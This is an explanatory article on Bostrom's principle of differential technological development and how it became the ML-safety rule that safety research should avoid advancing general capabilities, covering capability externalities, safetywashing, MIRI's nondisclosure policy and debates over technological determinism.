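# Differential technological development and the rule against advancing capabilities in machine learning safety research

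## What is the rule against advancing capabilities in safety research?

The rule against advancing capabilities is a guideline for machine learning safety researchers to choose projects that aim to make AI systems safer without making them more capable in general. It comes from differential technological development, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 principle of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) sets out the rule for working researchers, as part of a guide to judging how a piece of AI research affects the risk of catastrophe.

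Machine learning (ML) is the technique behind most current AI systems. Engineers run a training procedure that adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, until the model's outputs on example data are good enough. They do not write its behaviour as instructions, as they would for ordinary software. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) argued that the safety methods of ordinary software are therefore a poor guide for ML, because nobody can tell how a model will behave by reading its weights, and no short patch will rid it of errors.

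### What ML safety research covers

Hendrycks and colleagues defined ML safety research as ML research that aims to make the adoption of ML more beneficial, with an emphasis on long-term risks and on rare events with severe consequences. They focused on problems that they expected to get worse as models became more capable, or to become harder within the decade for other reasons. The rule depends on a similar distinction between problems that go away as models improve and problems that don't. The rest of the field will solve the first kind without help from safety researchers.

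They divided the field into four areas. Robustness research develops models that withstand attackers and unusual situations. For example, a self-driving car should ignore a stop sign that a traffic officer is holding upside down. Monitoring research gives human operators ways to detect misuse, unexpected behaviour and functions hidden in a model. Alignment research concerns models that represent and safely pursue human values that are hard to specify. Systemic safety research uses ML to address wider threats to how people handle AI, such as cyberattacks.

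Hendrycks and Mazeika tie these areas together with a formula from general risk analysis:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The multiplication sign only means that the terms interact, so the formula does not yield a number. For example, the owners of a chemical plant can reduce hazard by using less dangerous chemicals, exposure by building far from towns, or vulnerability by giving the workers protective clothing. In ML, robustness research reduces vulnerability, monitoring reduces exposure, alignment reduces the hazard in the model itself, and systemic safety addresses all three.

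Much of this research is concerned with existential risk (x-risk), the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. The rule makes sense only if the growth of general capability could itself lead to a catastrophe. If ordinary accidents were the only concern, a smarter model that makes fewer mistakes would simply be a better product, and nobody would ask its makers to hold back.

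### Safety metrics and general capabilities

A safety metric is a measured quantity that stands for a safety goal. ML researchers make progress by trying to beat one another's scores on shared tests, so a goal like "the system should alert its operator when it meets something new" has to become a score before many of them can work on it. For that goal, a researcher gives a detector a mix of ordinary and unusual inputs and records how well it separates them. For robustness against attackers, the metric may be the share of manipulated images that a model still classifies correctly. Calibration metrics measure how closely a model's predicted probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. If a calibrated model gives a 70% chance of rain on many days, it rains on about 70% of them.

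A better score on a safety metric may mean that somebody solved the safety problem, or only that the model got better at nearly everything.

General capabilities are abilities useful across most tasks. Hendrycks and Mazeika's examples are a model's accuracy on typical tasks, its reasoning on typical problems and its ability to make a sequence of decisions in a typical environment. They say "typical" because no learning method beats any other when performance is averaged over every task that one could define mathematically (the "no free lunch" theorem), so generality in that sense would be meaningless.

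Hendrycks and Mazeika also wrote a questionnaire for safety paper authors, with a longer list of what they count as general capabilities, including prediction, classification, efficiency, data compression, planning, optimisation and recursive self-improvement. The list also includes helpfulness and the execution of clear instructions, which may surprise newcomers, since it would be natural to call a model safer if it does what its user asks. To help identify general capabilities, the questionnaire also asks authors to consider whether general cognitive ability or educational attainment strongly predicts the same skill in people.

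The term "capabilities" here doesn't include skill in a single application. For example, a better climate model helps climate scientists but does almost nothing to improve a system that writes code or plans a journey.

Some evidence suggests that general capabilities are correlated closely enough to treat as one quantity. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) analysed the scores of 26 chat models on twelve standard tests, which covered subjects including mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. The single dimension along which the models differed most accounted for about 71% of the variation in scores. For 27 base models, which lack the later training that turns a model into an assistant, the figure was 78%. So a model that beats another at mathematics will usually beat it at medical questions too. The figure depends on the choice of tests, though, and none of these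 twelve required a model to act in an environment over many steps, so the result is stronger evidence about knowledge and reasoning than about planning.

### Capability externalities

A capability externality is a gain in general capabilities as a side effect of work meant to improve safety. Suppose a laboratory uses a model to name the species of microorganism in microscope images. If the species wasn't in the training data, the model still returns one of the names it has, perhaps with high confidence. A safety researcher would like the laboratory to get a warning instead.

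One way to produce the warning is to add a detector and keep the model's weights fixed. For each image, the detector computes an anomaly score from numbers the model already produces, such as the probability of its best guess. If the score passes a threshold, a person looks at the image. A better formula for the score lets the detector catch more unfamiliar organisms, while the model names familiar ones exactly as well as before. Hendrycks, reviewing the areas of ML safety in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, writes that most anomaly detection research has this form. He judges that keeping the model fixed largely avoids capability externalities.

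The researcher could also train a better model, perhaps by using more images or by pretraining it on a large general dataset before training it for its particular job. The new model names familiar organisms more accurately, and its confidence drops more reliably on unfamiliar ones, so the detection score rises here too. But the same training method would also improve a model that reads X-rays or sorts parcels. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite pretraining as a real example because it makes models more accurate and easier to extend, and also helps with several robustness and monitoring goals.

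No one could tell the two projects apart from their detection scores alone. Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate the difference with a choice between two successors to a model A. Model B scores higher than A on the safety metric but no higher on general capabilities. Model C scores higher on both, and its gain in general capabilities is the externality.

Whether work on a safety goal also advances capabilities sometimes depends on how broadly a researcher frames the goal. Hendrycks and Mazeika, for example, split truthfulness into accuracy (having correct beliefs), calibration (attaching the right confidence to them) and honesty (reporting them as they are). Making a model more accurate makes it more capable, so they advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty directly.

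### The weak and the strict form

In its weak form, the rule is that safety research should improve safety more than it improves general capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika call this improving the balance between the two or, loosely, the safety–capabilities ratio, and they want researchers to show the improvement with measurements. They suggest the strict form as the more cautious policy, under which safety research should leave general capabilities unchanged, or nearly so.

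The detector on the fixed model satisfies both forms of the rule. The better-trained model breaks the strict form, and it also breaks the weak form if detection improved only as much as one would expect from any model of that accuracy. The two forms disagree about a method with a large safety gain and a small capability gain. A researcher who follows the weak form can pursue it, but one who follows the strict form should look for another project or a version of the method without the capability gain.

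Both forms apply only to safety researchers. Hendrycks and Mazeika expect other researchers to keep advancing capabilities, and they warn against treating the two groups as opponents. They compare safety researchers to security engineers, who work alongside other software engineers.

Neither form counts against a method that makes a model less capable. When Hendrycks reviewed the area, adversarial training, which trains a model on images altered to fool it, sharply reduced accuracy on ordinary images. A method like that has no capability externality. The loss of accuracy may still keep companies from adopting it, which the questionnaire covers separately, under competitive pressure.

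The rule also applies beyond the model a researcher trains. The questionnaire covers work that would "facilitate research towards" general capabilities, so a finding that other people could use to build stronger models counts, even if the paper contains no stronger model. This makes the strict form much harder to check than it sounds, because a researcher can test a model before and after a change but can't test what readers will do with the idea.

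In 2024 Ren and colleagues, a group that again included Hendrycks and Mazeika, made the distinction part of the field's definition. They defined AI safety in ML research as a set of research goals that are "empirically separable from generic capabilities advancements". A project that improves safety by making models smarter could be safety research with an unwelcome side effect under the 2021 definition, but it has a weaker claim to be called safety research under the 2024 one. Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as progress on safety.

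### Why hold back, if capability is not bad?

Hendrycks and Mazeika call the effect of greater capability on safety mixed, and the rule does not rest on a claim that capability is bad. A more intelligent model can avoid failures that a weaker one would not, and strong AI might help people make wiser decisions. But a more intelligent model can also do more damage if it acts destructively or if somebody directs it to, and people might lose control of it. They compare this with the old distinction between intellectual and moral virtues, under which an agent can be knowledgeable, quick-witted and rigorous without being honest or kind. They add that humanity will eventually need greater capabilities to reach its full potential.

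One reason Hendrycks and Mazeika give for safety researchers to avoid advancing capabilities is that safety research should make safety improve more than it would have by default. If detection gets better whenever models get better, developers building better models will deliver that gain anyway, and the safety researcher adds little.

The other reason is the worry that safety research with capability externalities may shorten timelines and leave less time to prepare. Timelines are estimates of when AI systems of a stated high capability will arrive, and research "shortens" them if it brings that date forward. This argument needs four premises. If any of them is false, holding back either gains no time or gains time that doesn't help.

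1. Growth in general capabilities brings danger nearer. Hendrycks and Mazeika write that work on safety agendas can "hasten the onset of AI risks". The thought is that the gravest risks come from systems more capable than today's, so whatever speeds up the general advance also brings those systems sooner.

2. A safety researcher's contribution to that growth is large enough to matter. What counts is the difference between the date at which a capability arrives with the researcher's work and the date at which it would have arrived without it. If another group would have published the same method a month later, the work brought that method forward by a month, however important the method turns out to be.

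3. People use the time gained well. Hendrycks and colleagues give reasons to think that safety work cannot be rushed. They cite an estimate from a report for the US Department of Defense that about 75% of the most critical decisions for a system's safety fall early in its development. They also hold that a safety solution has to stand for some time before anyone should trust it, and point to a proof of the four colour theorem in mathematics that passed peer review and went unchallenged for years before somebody found the flaw. Extra time helps to the extent that such work, or the laws and institutions around AI, moves forward during it.

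4. Competitors do not cancel the restraint. If one laboratory leaves a method alone and a rival develops it at once, the date does not move, and the rival may be the less careful of the two. Hendrycks and colleagues expect competition to push companies towards shortcuts on safety. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, which by their account went to market with unsafe design choices because Boeing wanted to keep pace with its competitors, and which then crashed twice within five months and killed 346 people.

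## What does the principle of differential technological development claim?

The principle began as an answer to the problem of competitors. In *Existential Risks*, a 2002 survey of ways humanity might destroy itself, Bostrom doubted that governments could prevent the development of a dangerous technology if it was lucrative. There are many independent powers, nobody can monitor them all, and some technologies need neither rare materials nor large factories, so someone would probably evade a ban on them.

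How much a violation of a ban matters depends on the technology. If a few firms keep making ozone-destroying chemicals despite a ban, the ozone layer can still recover, so imperfect enforcement may be good enough. Bostrom contrasts this with microscopic robots that copy themselves in the natural environment, for which a single violation could end humanity. Bans are too weak for a case like that, but he thought people could still affect how fast various technologies develop, and perhaps the order in which they arrive. His principle is advice on how to use that influence.

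Bostrom's main example is nanotechnology. Suppose a leading laboratory has built an assembler, a machine that can make a wide range of objects to atomic precision from a design, some chemicals and a supply of energy. Suppose also that other laboratories will soon have their own assemblers, that plans for a destructive self-copying robot are already on the internet, and that the robot is much easier to build than a defence against it. Somebody would eventually release the robot, so Bostrom wants defensive systems in place before many independent powers have the offensive capability. If the assembler comes first anyway, his fallback is to limit its use temporarily, monitor it thoroughly and, in the extreme case, use force against a state that refuses to take part.

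Suppose a weapon arrives in year 10 and the defence against it arrives in year 15, leaving the world exposed for five years. Bringing the defence forward to year 10 or delaying the weapon until year 15 would remove the exposure. Delaying both by five years would still leave the world exposed for five years.

Bostrom applied the same reasoning to superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in nearly every field, and concluded that it should be developed early. He argued that people would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that a superintelligence could speed up nanotechnology research enough to shorten the gap between weapon and defence. If research ran five times as fast, the five-year gap above would shrink to one year.

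Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, objects that this works only if superintelligence helps the defence at least as much as the offence. He suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as an application of the principle, and he wonders whether the 2002 verdict reflected concerns about nanotechnology at the time.

### Do bans really fail?

Bostrom's pessimism about bans is partly right. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* reviews a long list of attempts to restrain technologies and finds that none fully worked. In the 1990s the US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption through export controls, but code crosses borders too easily for the controls to work. After decades of drug prohibition, production and use are still widespread, while legitimate research on the drugs has shrunk drastically.

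Other attempts to restrict technologies did better. A 1995 United Nations protocol prohibited blinding laser weapons before anyone had used them on a battlefield, and interest in them appears to have stayed low. Most countries banned human reproductive cloning, which few people wanted. Controls on materials and components, backed by political pressure, have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. Sandberg concludes that bans can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when one body makes the decision and enforces it. Bans tend to fail when the technology is cheap, easy to hide and in demand.

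Nielsen thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly. An imperfect ban can still be worth having, just as a front-door lock is worth having even though it won't stop a determined burglar. He adds that a technology's commercial potential can change. Public opposition seems to have made some kinds of nuclear technology so expensive to develop that nobody developed them, even though no law prohibited them. This correction is fair, but it leaves the principle mostly intact, since an imperfect ban that delays a dangerous technology is one way of slowing it.

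### The later versions

Bostrom reworded the principle in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) and used the same definition in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction of the book's argument for a university seminar, gives the new wording, under which one should slow "dangerous and harmful technologies, especially ones that raise the level of existential risk". The definition now explicitly mentions existential risk, including risk from nature. It also refers to slowing the development of dangerous technologies, rather than their "implementation" as in the 2002 version, so it more clearly covers research.

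The 2019 paper is about technologies that would let small groups do enormous damage. Nuclear weapons happen to require rare materials and costly plants. If people had been able to set off a chain reaction with household ingredients, civilisation might not have survived the discovery. If such an invention is possible, there is a strong reason to care about which technologies are developed first.

Toby Ord emphasizes protective technologies in *The Precipice* (2020). He writes that preventing a risky technology may be too difficult, but that people may be able to reduce existential risk by speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

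There are two good reasons to prefer that half. A post for Convergence Analysis, a group that studies existential risk, gives the political one: people generally like new technology, funding and access to knowledge, so an attempt to restrict them meets more resistance than an attempt to add something useful. (The post also covers "differential intellectual progress", a later extension of the idea to insights of all kinds.)

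The other reason is that it takes only one group's decision for a technology to be built. Suppose twenty laboratories independently judge whether to build a harmful technology, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that it is beneficial. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Sandberg points out that the same effect helps protective technology. If twenty funders consider a vaccine project and nineteen wrongly turn it down, the twentieth can still pay for it.

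### Order, gradualness and date

People who want a technology to come "slower" may want different things. MichaelA (2021), in *"Slower tech development" can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now*, distinguishes three, and a commenter on the post gave an example of each from biotechnology.

A different order means that a dangerous technology arrives after something that makes it safer. For example, benchtop DNA printers could let a buyer make dangerous sequences without going through a supplier, so it would be better if good screening methods came first. If researchers finish the screening methods two years early, the order may improve even though the printers arrive on the same date as before.

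A more gradual course means many small steps instead of a few large ones. The commenter's example is releasing gene drives, which are genetic changes that spread through wild populations, in small steps so that ecologists can observe the effects of each step before the next. People also get warnings and can work on the risks once they can see what the technology looks like. Delaying a technology doesn't guarantee these benefits. In AI, delay could make progress less gradual, because more computing hardware will have accumulated by the time better software arrives, and the software could then produce a bigger jump in capability. Capability that existing hardware would allow but nobody has yet achieved is called an overhang.

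Delaying a technology can also help, even if the order and pace of development stay the same. Some scientists want a society-wide conversation before anyone makes heritable edits to human embryos. They want time for norms to form, and don't need any particular invention to come first. MichaelA describes delay as less targeted than improving the order but also less brittle, because the extra time can help efforts that nobody identified in advance. People disagree about how valuable such extra time would be in AI.

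Bostrom's nanotechnology argument is about the order in which technologies arrive. Someone who accepts it can consistently oppose a general slowdown, and can even want the whole field to move faster if that would speed up defences the most.

### When is the principle workable?

In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) adapt the idea for research funders and regulators. They propose looking for cases in which one technology reduces the risk of another, then changing the relative timing of the two technologies. They distinguish three classes of risk-reducing technology. The examples below are from Sandberg, who also worked on the paper.

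| Class | How it reduces the risk | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Safety technology | Modifies the risky technology | Carbon capture at a fossil-fuel power plant; coded locks on nuclear weapons |
| Defensive technology | Leaves the risky technology as it is | Seat belts and airbags |
| Substitute technology | Provides similar benefits with less risk | Solar power; replacements for ozone-depleting chemicals |

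The border between the first two classes is blurry. Sandberg counts crumple zones as defensive technology because they don't change the basic car technology, but they could equally be called a modification of the car.

Differential technological development requires that people can anticipate or identify what a technology will do and can affect when it arrives relative to other technologies. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible.

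Attempts to anticipate the dangers of a technology have a mixed record. In the 1960s Pyotr Ufimtsev worked in the Soviet Union on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep his results secret, and American engineers later used a translation of his book for the stealth bomber. Nuclear weapons were easier to foresee, because physicists knew how much more energy a nuclear reaction releases than a chemical one. Sandberg expects anticipation to work best when the danger follows from a defining feature of the technology, as it did with nuclear weapons, when improvements come in small steps, or when the technology spreads slowly enough for people to watch its effects.

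Solar power is the best-documented success in making a technology arrive sooner. The price of a solar module has fallen by about 20% with every doubling of the total volume shipped, so ten doublings bring it down to about 11% of where it started. Buying panels while they are still too expensive to compete therefore makes cheap panels available sooner. The Manhattan and Apollo projects also achieved their goals sooner, probably by a decade or more, but Sandberg considers them poor models because each took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget.

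Solar power also illustrates Sandbrink and colleagues' claim that the approach can still help late in the spread of a harmful technology, since fossil fuels were widely used long before solar power became cheap.

Some protective technology gets developed without special effort. The first commercial jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, had three crashes in its first year, and other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft. Nielsen's explanation is that the market rewarded safety because passengers bore the risk immediately and visibly. He expects markets to undersupply protection when the harm falls on outsiders, takes decades or is hard to measure. A funder who follows the principle can add most in those cases.

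In 2022, Sandbrink and colleagues proposed a "responsible innovation principle". By late 2023 they had scaled back the claim, and their revised paper describes it as "one lens" for generating options, which decision-makers then have to weigh against other considerations.

Sandberg cautions that the approach is less likely to work for general-purpose technologies, because they have many effects that are hard to predict. Yet he treats AI as a clear case for it, since powerful AI without a way to make it safe looks disastrous. The two positions are compatible if a protective method is easier to judge than the technology it protects against, and he observes that people disagree less about what makes things safer than about whether a technology is good overall.

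### Which technologies are dangerous?

Even that easier judgement can go wrong. A good shield against nuclear missiles may make a country more willing to strike first, even though it looks like an obvious defence, because the country has less to fear from retaliation. Its rivals may act rashly because they expect a first strike. Nielsen uses Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield as one of several examples of technologies that the definition fails to sort. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who keeps it for his own side, although Nielsen thinks vaccines clearly reduce risk overall.

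Informed people disagree about Nielsen's other examples. In 2019 Bostrom warned against forms of geoengineering that would let individuals drastically alter the climate, while other people see geoengineering as protection against climate change. Bostrom's 2002 list of risk-reducing technologies included surveillance, which Nielsen expects to increase risk by default. When Nielsen asks about devices that connect brains to computers, some people tell him they are obviously defensive and others say they are obviously offensive.

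In most of these cases the effect depends on who has the technology and which institutions restrain them. Bostrom came close to conceding this in 2002, when he wrote that a development that helps offence and defence equally is neutral for security, unless it is made by countries "we identify as responsible", in which case it is an advantage. Sorting technologies by danger therefore takes political judgement as well as technical forecasting, and rival governments will not sort them the same way.

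A technology's classification can also become outdated. Convergence Analysis notes that later inventions can make an existing technology more or less dangerous, and that many technologies are dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge can be used to protect or to harm. Its post also distinguishes reducing risk from doing good. Delaying a technology that carries a minute risk but would greatly improve people's lives fits the principle, yet could still be a mistake.

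Nielsen doubts that the category is defined well enough to guide long-range decisions, which worries him because funders increasingly use the label to choose projects. Still, he finds it clear enough for flame-retardant building materials and aircraft safety, and for harder cases he recommends repeated evaluation by independent people. This seems the right response, because the ambiguities make the principle a poor rule for classifying whole technologies in advance but leave it usable where a specific threat and a specific defence have already been identified.

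### Is the course of technology already fixed?

A more radical objection is that such choices make no difference, because somebody will build any feasible technology even if one country cuts its funding. *Differential technological development*, an introduction on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes at length Bostrom's answer in *Superintelligence*. He is willing to suppose that, unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology could give them, which he calls the technological completion conjecture. Even if the conjecture is true, funding decisions can change when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances.

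Bostrom also notices that scientists almost never make the futility argument when a government offers to increase their budget, although it would apply there too. Self-serving bias may explain this, but he gives another possible explanation. Let B be a small benefit to the country that develops a technology and H a larger harm that everyone shares. A country that thinks the technology is coming anyway expects −H if it abstains and B − H if it takes part, so it takes part. This reasoning is valid as long as abstaining changes nothing, but if abstaining would delay or reduce the harm, the comparison leaves out the main reason to abstain.

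Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, defended a much stronger claim in its 2025 essay *The future of AI is already written*, that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", whatever anyone chooses. If so, Bostrom's reply fails, because it requires that people can change the order, or at least the timing. *Technocalvinism* (Drago, 2025) quotes the essay extensively and argues against it.

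Mechanize's evidence is that separate societies keep inventing the same things. When the Spanish reached the Aztecs in 1519, after more than 10,000 years of separate development, they found irrigation, street grids, currency and professional armies. Mechanize also compares nuclear energy with nuclear weapons. Governments could restrict nuclear energy because coal and gas could replace it, but nuclear weapons have no substitute, and many countries built them. Mechanize concludes that humanity cannot forgo a technology that gives an overwhelming economic or military advantage, but may be able to delay or regulate it.

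Drago replies that the peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but never built carts. This example is weaker than it looks because Mechanize claims only a rough pattern, which allows for some exceptions. His example of renewable energy is better. Governments and investors supported solar and wind power for years before either could compete with fossil fuels. Mechanize says a technology is easy to restrain when a good substitute exists, and here the substitute exists because people chose to fund it.

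Another gap, according to Kulveit in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, is that the essay assumes humanity will stay as badly coordinated as it is now, whereas a better-coordinated civilisation could choose its path. Even if the path were completely inevitable, that would not show that anyone should hurry. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply from a self-described technodeterminist, says the essay argues at length that technology determines how societies turn out, but gives only a paragraph and a half to the claim that a highly automated world will be good.

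Mechanize's best evidence, the spread of nuclear weapons, is evidence against being able to give up a technology permanently. Bostrom had already conceded in 2002 that this is probably impossible when the technology has large commercial potential. But a defence can be developed earlier without anyone giving up a technology. Mechanize also accepts that delay may be possible, which implies that the timing of a technology can change.

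The order in which technologies arrive can be changed in some cases but not in others. Sandberg points out that telescopes had to wait for clear glass, but sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If vaccines had come first, the New World might have escaped its great epidemics. When a defence and a threat develop independently, money and effort can change which comes first. But some defences can only be built or tested once the threat exists, and in those cases people can only shorten the gap between them.

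## How did a principle about technologies become a rule for choosing ML research?

Bostrom's examples in 2002 were inventions such as vaccines and assemblers, and he was vague about who should act on his principle. In a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes, he wrote that the extent of people's influence "depends on how we define 'we'". Over the next twenty years, other writers made the principle more specific, applying it first to ideas, then to what a research institute should publish, and eventually to which projects an ML safety researcher should take on.

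### From inventions to ideas

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon widened the principle in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). They thought that for an intelligence explosion (a rapid advance of AI to superintelligence) to go well, people would have to not only develop the right technologies in the right order but also solve certain problems in decision theory (how an agent should choose) and value theory (what is good) before building the first superintelligent AI. Since a solution to a philosophical problem isn't a technology in the ordinary sense, they proposed a broader term, differential intellectual progress. It means prioritizing intellectual progress that reduces risk over intellectual progress that increases it, and it includes Bostrom's principle as a special case.

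For AI, they recommended that progress on safety outpace progress on capability, so that the first superhuman AI is safe. This advice compares total progress on safety with total progress on capability, so it gives little help to a researcher whose project would advance both.

Brian Tomasik brought the idea closer to individual decisions in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013). His main concern is suffering, so he would replace "risk" with "suffering" in the definition. As a rough generalisation, he thought that advancing technology may do more harm than good, while advancing social science probably does good, with less benefit per unit of effort from the humanities and the pure natural sciences. He listed faster computer hardware among the technologies that are probably bad to accelerate, partly because it would let more groups,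 including extreme ones, enter an AI arms race. He also asked whether he should encourage a cousin to study physics and philosophy or electrical engineering, and decided that these considerations slightly favoured physics and philosophy.

Tomasik warned that such categories contain many exceptions. Someone choosing a career would learn far more from analysing the particular job than from labelling it "technology" or "social science". The later rule for ML research has the same advantage, because it applies to individual projects.

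Tomasik also discussed the argument that a dangerous technology should be built early because people will take the risks seriously only when they can see the technology, and it is better that they see it while it is still weak. Bostrom calls this kind of reasoning second-guessing. Tomasik distrusts it because it can justify any speed, since slowing down leaves more time for reflection and speeding up gives people an earlier warning. For artificial consciousness, he recommended putting effort into philosophy, since existing engineering already gave philosophers plenty to discuss.

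### Keeping results private

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that researches AI alignment, turned a similar worry into a publication policy. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018), its executive director, Nate Soares, announced that MIRI would keep most results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific safety benefit. He called this "nondisclosed-by-default" research.

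MIRI was working on what Soares called deconfusion, or finding concepts clear enough to state the alignment problem precisely. He didn't know whether these concepts would also help people build more capable AI, and he gave an analogy for each possibility.

MIRI's insights might be harmless, like interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound so that the user knows how large the rounding error could be. Interval arithmetic is a new way of doing arithmetic, but it will never speed up the calculations that ML depends on. If MIRI's insights were like this, the institute should distribute them as widely as possible.

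They might instead resemble probability theory. Probability theory alone can't recognise a cat in a picture, and an engineer can build an image classifier without thinking about it much, but it was central to how people discovered machine learning. Such an insight might open new directions in capabilities research years later that nobody could have predicted when it was published. Soares found both possibilities plausible and concluded that MIRI should delay releases, potentially for very long periods.

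Soares acknowledged that the case for delay is weaker if timelines are short. If deep learning was about to produce AI with human-level generality, a new theory would have little time to influence capabilities research, and most of its effect would come from direct use on existing systems. But MIRI's staff disagreed about timelines, and he was unwilling to adopt a policy that was safe only if timelines were short.

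He also thought that worrying about capabilities was making his researchers less creative. They reported flinching away from ideas whose implications they hadn't had time to consider, and thinking more freely at closed retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. Under the new policy, researchers could share an idea with colleagues first and consider its dangers when someone wanted to publish it. The evidence for this benefit is the researchers' own impressions, which are weak evidence that they discovered more.

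Much of the case for secrecy was unrelated to danger. Soares expected faster progress if nobody had to explain half-finished ideas to outsiders, and he thought outsiders would get little from those ideas. He compared MIRI's results to Michael Faraday's journals, which were much less useful to other people than the equations James Clerk Maxwell later distilled from that line of work. So the policy might have been sensible even if MIRI's research had no capability externalities. Soares acknowledged that it would make it harder to collaborate with the few outside researchers working on the same problems.

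In Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, cautiously welcomed the step as useful, "if only so that it generates data for the community" about its consequences. In its own charter, OpenAI said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing in future. This forecast was about publication and did not limit what OpenAI's researchers could work on.

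An institute that keeps its work secret can study anything and decide afterward what is safe to release. This may suit a small group of theorists, but it suits ordinary ML research badly because ML researchers build on one another's published methods. A safety field that wanted to recruit them would need to consider safety earlier, when choosing projects.

### The Pragmatic AI Safety programme

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* gave the ML community a research agenda in 2021 but said less about the concern behind it, existential risk. Hendrycks later explained that he and his coauthors were writing for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of that risk. In 2022, he and Thomas Woodside covered many of the same research areas and discussed the motive openly in *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of posts that also required the research to have minimal capability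 externalities.

The programme has three "pillars". One is to follow the precedents of ML research, since the ML community has a good record of solving technical problems. These precedents include breaking a long-term goal into small problems, measuring progress on each, and making researchers convince anonymous reviewers that their work is valuable. Another is the condition on capability externalities. The third is a "sociotechnical systems view" that preventing catastrophes also requires better incentives, protocols and safety culture.

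Hendrycks and Mazeika developed this last point in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, a supplement to the posts. Accidents in complex systems rarely have a single root cause. Whether a developer avoids one may depend on the size of its safety team's computing budget, the cost of adding a safety feature or the pressure to release a product quickly. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore think it is a mistake to demand that every safety project show how its result would directly prevent a particular failure. The same reasoning should apply to harm, since a paper can also contribute to stronger AI indirectly.

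The programme asked researchers to avoid capability gains, rather than only to do more good than harm, because Woodside and Hendrycks wanted a field that could take in many more people without hastening the danger it was meant to prevent. They thought that much of the older, theoretical safety research couldn't grow this way because it was "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that its researchers were still uncertain which problems and methods to pursue. Safety research on deep learning could absorb more people, but some of it also advanced capabilities, and they judged that kind "not safely scalable to a broader research community".

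Suppose, for illustration, that the side effects of each researcher's work bring dangerous AI forward by one hour a year. If these effects simply added up, 50 researchers would bring it forward by about two days a year, and 5,000 by about seven months. The total would probably be smaller, since people in a large field duplicate one another's findings.

But growth multiplies the safety benefits as well. If each project does more good than harm, then on the same simple assumption so do 5,000 of them. The argument for strictness needs a further premise. It might be that the benefits level off sooner than the side effects as the field grows, or that people's judgement gets worse. Under the weak form of the rule, each researcher weighs a safety gain against a capability gain, and a researcher with a career to build has a reason to decide in favour of publishing. A handful of careful people might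 weigh the two fairly, but thousands of newcomers are less likely to. This second premise seems the better defence of the strict form, and it fits the posts' warning against advancing capabilities "in the name of safety".

Hendrycks and Mazeika also considered the objection that some long-term safety problems can't be studied until models reason better, so safety researchers have to help improve them. They replied that there were already many important, tractable and neglected problems to work on, whereas capabilities research was not neglected. They added that safety researchers could let the rest of the community develop the capability and study it afterwards. Tomasik gave much the same answer about artificial consciousness. This answer works well for a researcher who has other good projects, but less well if the most important safety problems appear only in stronger models.

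Another objection was that visible safety work could create a false sense of security and lead companies to deploy models earlier. Hendrycks and Mazeika took this as a warning for the future, but didn't think it was yet the main problem because many companies in 2022 lacked credible safety efforts. Safety research could speed up the use of AI in this way without improving any model, so measuring capabilities wouldn't reveal the effect.

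### What changed between 2002 and 2022?

Hendrycks and Mazeika say that safety researchers can differentially improve safety while others advance general capabilities, and they cite Bostrom's 2002 paper at the word "differentially". Their idea comes from Bostrom's, but the advice had changed considerably by the time they wrote.

Bostrom's proposals required powerful actors such as governments, which can fund vaccine research or restrict work on pathogens. His fallback for nanotechnology even included force against uncooperative states. The 2022 rule is for individual researchers and their teams, who mostly choose their own projects and can follow it immediately, without a treaty or inspections. But a single researcher's choice will usually have a much smaller effect than a government's, perhaps too small to matter.

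The move to machine learning also changed what had to be separated. Vaccines and pathogens are different objects, so a funder can support work on vaccines without supporting work on pathogens. But safety and capability are often properties of the same model. For example, an agent with a better world model (its internal picture of how its surroundings work) can do more and is also less likely to cause unintended side effects. An agent that plans further ahead can achieve harder goals, but it may also be more careful about irreversible actions. A researcher can't publish the safety benefit of such an improvement without also publishing the capability gain. The rule is therefore usable only where some methods improve safety separately from capability, and researchers have to measure which ones do.

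The 2022 rule keeps Bostrom's advice to speed up protective work but weakens his advice to slow dangerous work. Under the rule, safety researchers only have to avoid speeding up capabilities research themselves. Suppose general capabilities would advance by 100 units in a year, with safety researchers contributing 2 of them. If those researchers all follow the strict form of the rule, capabilities still advance by 98 units. Under Bostrom's original principle, people should also look for ways to reduce the 98.

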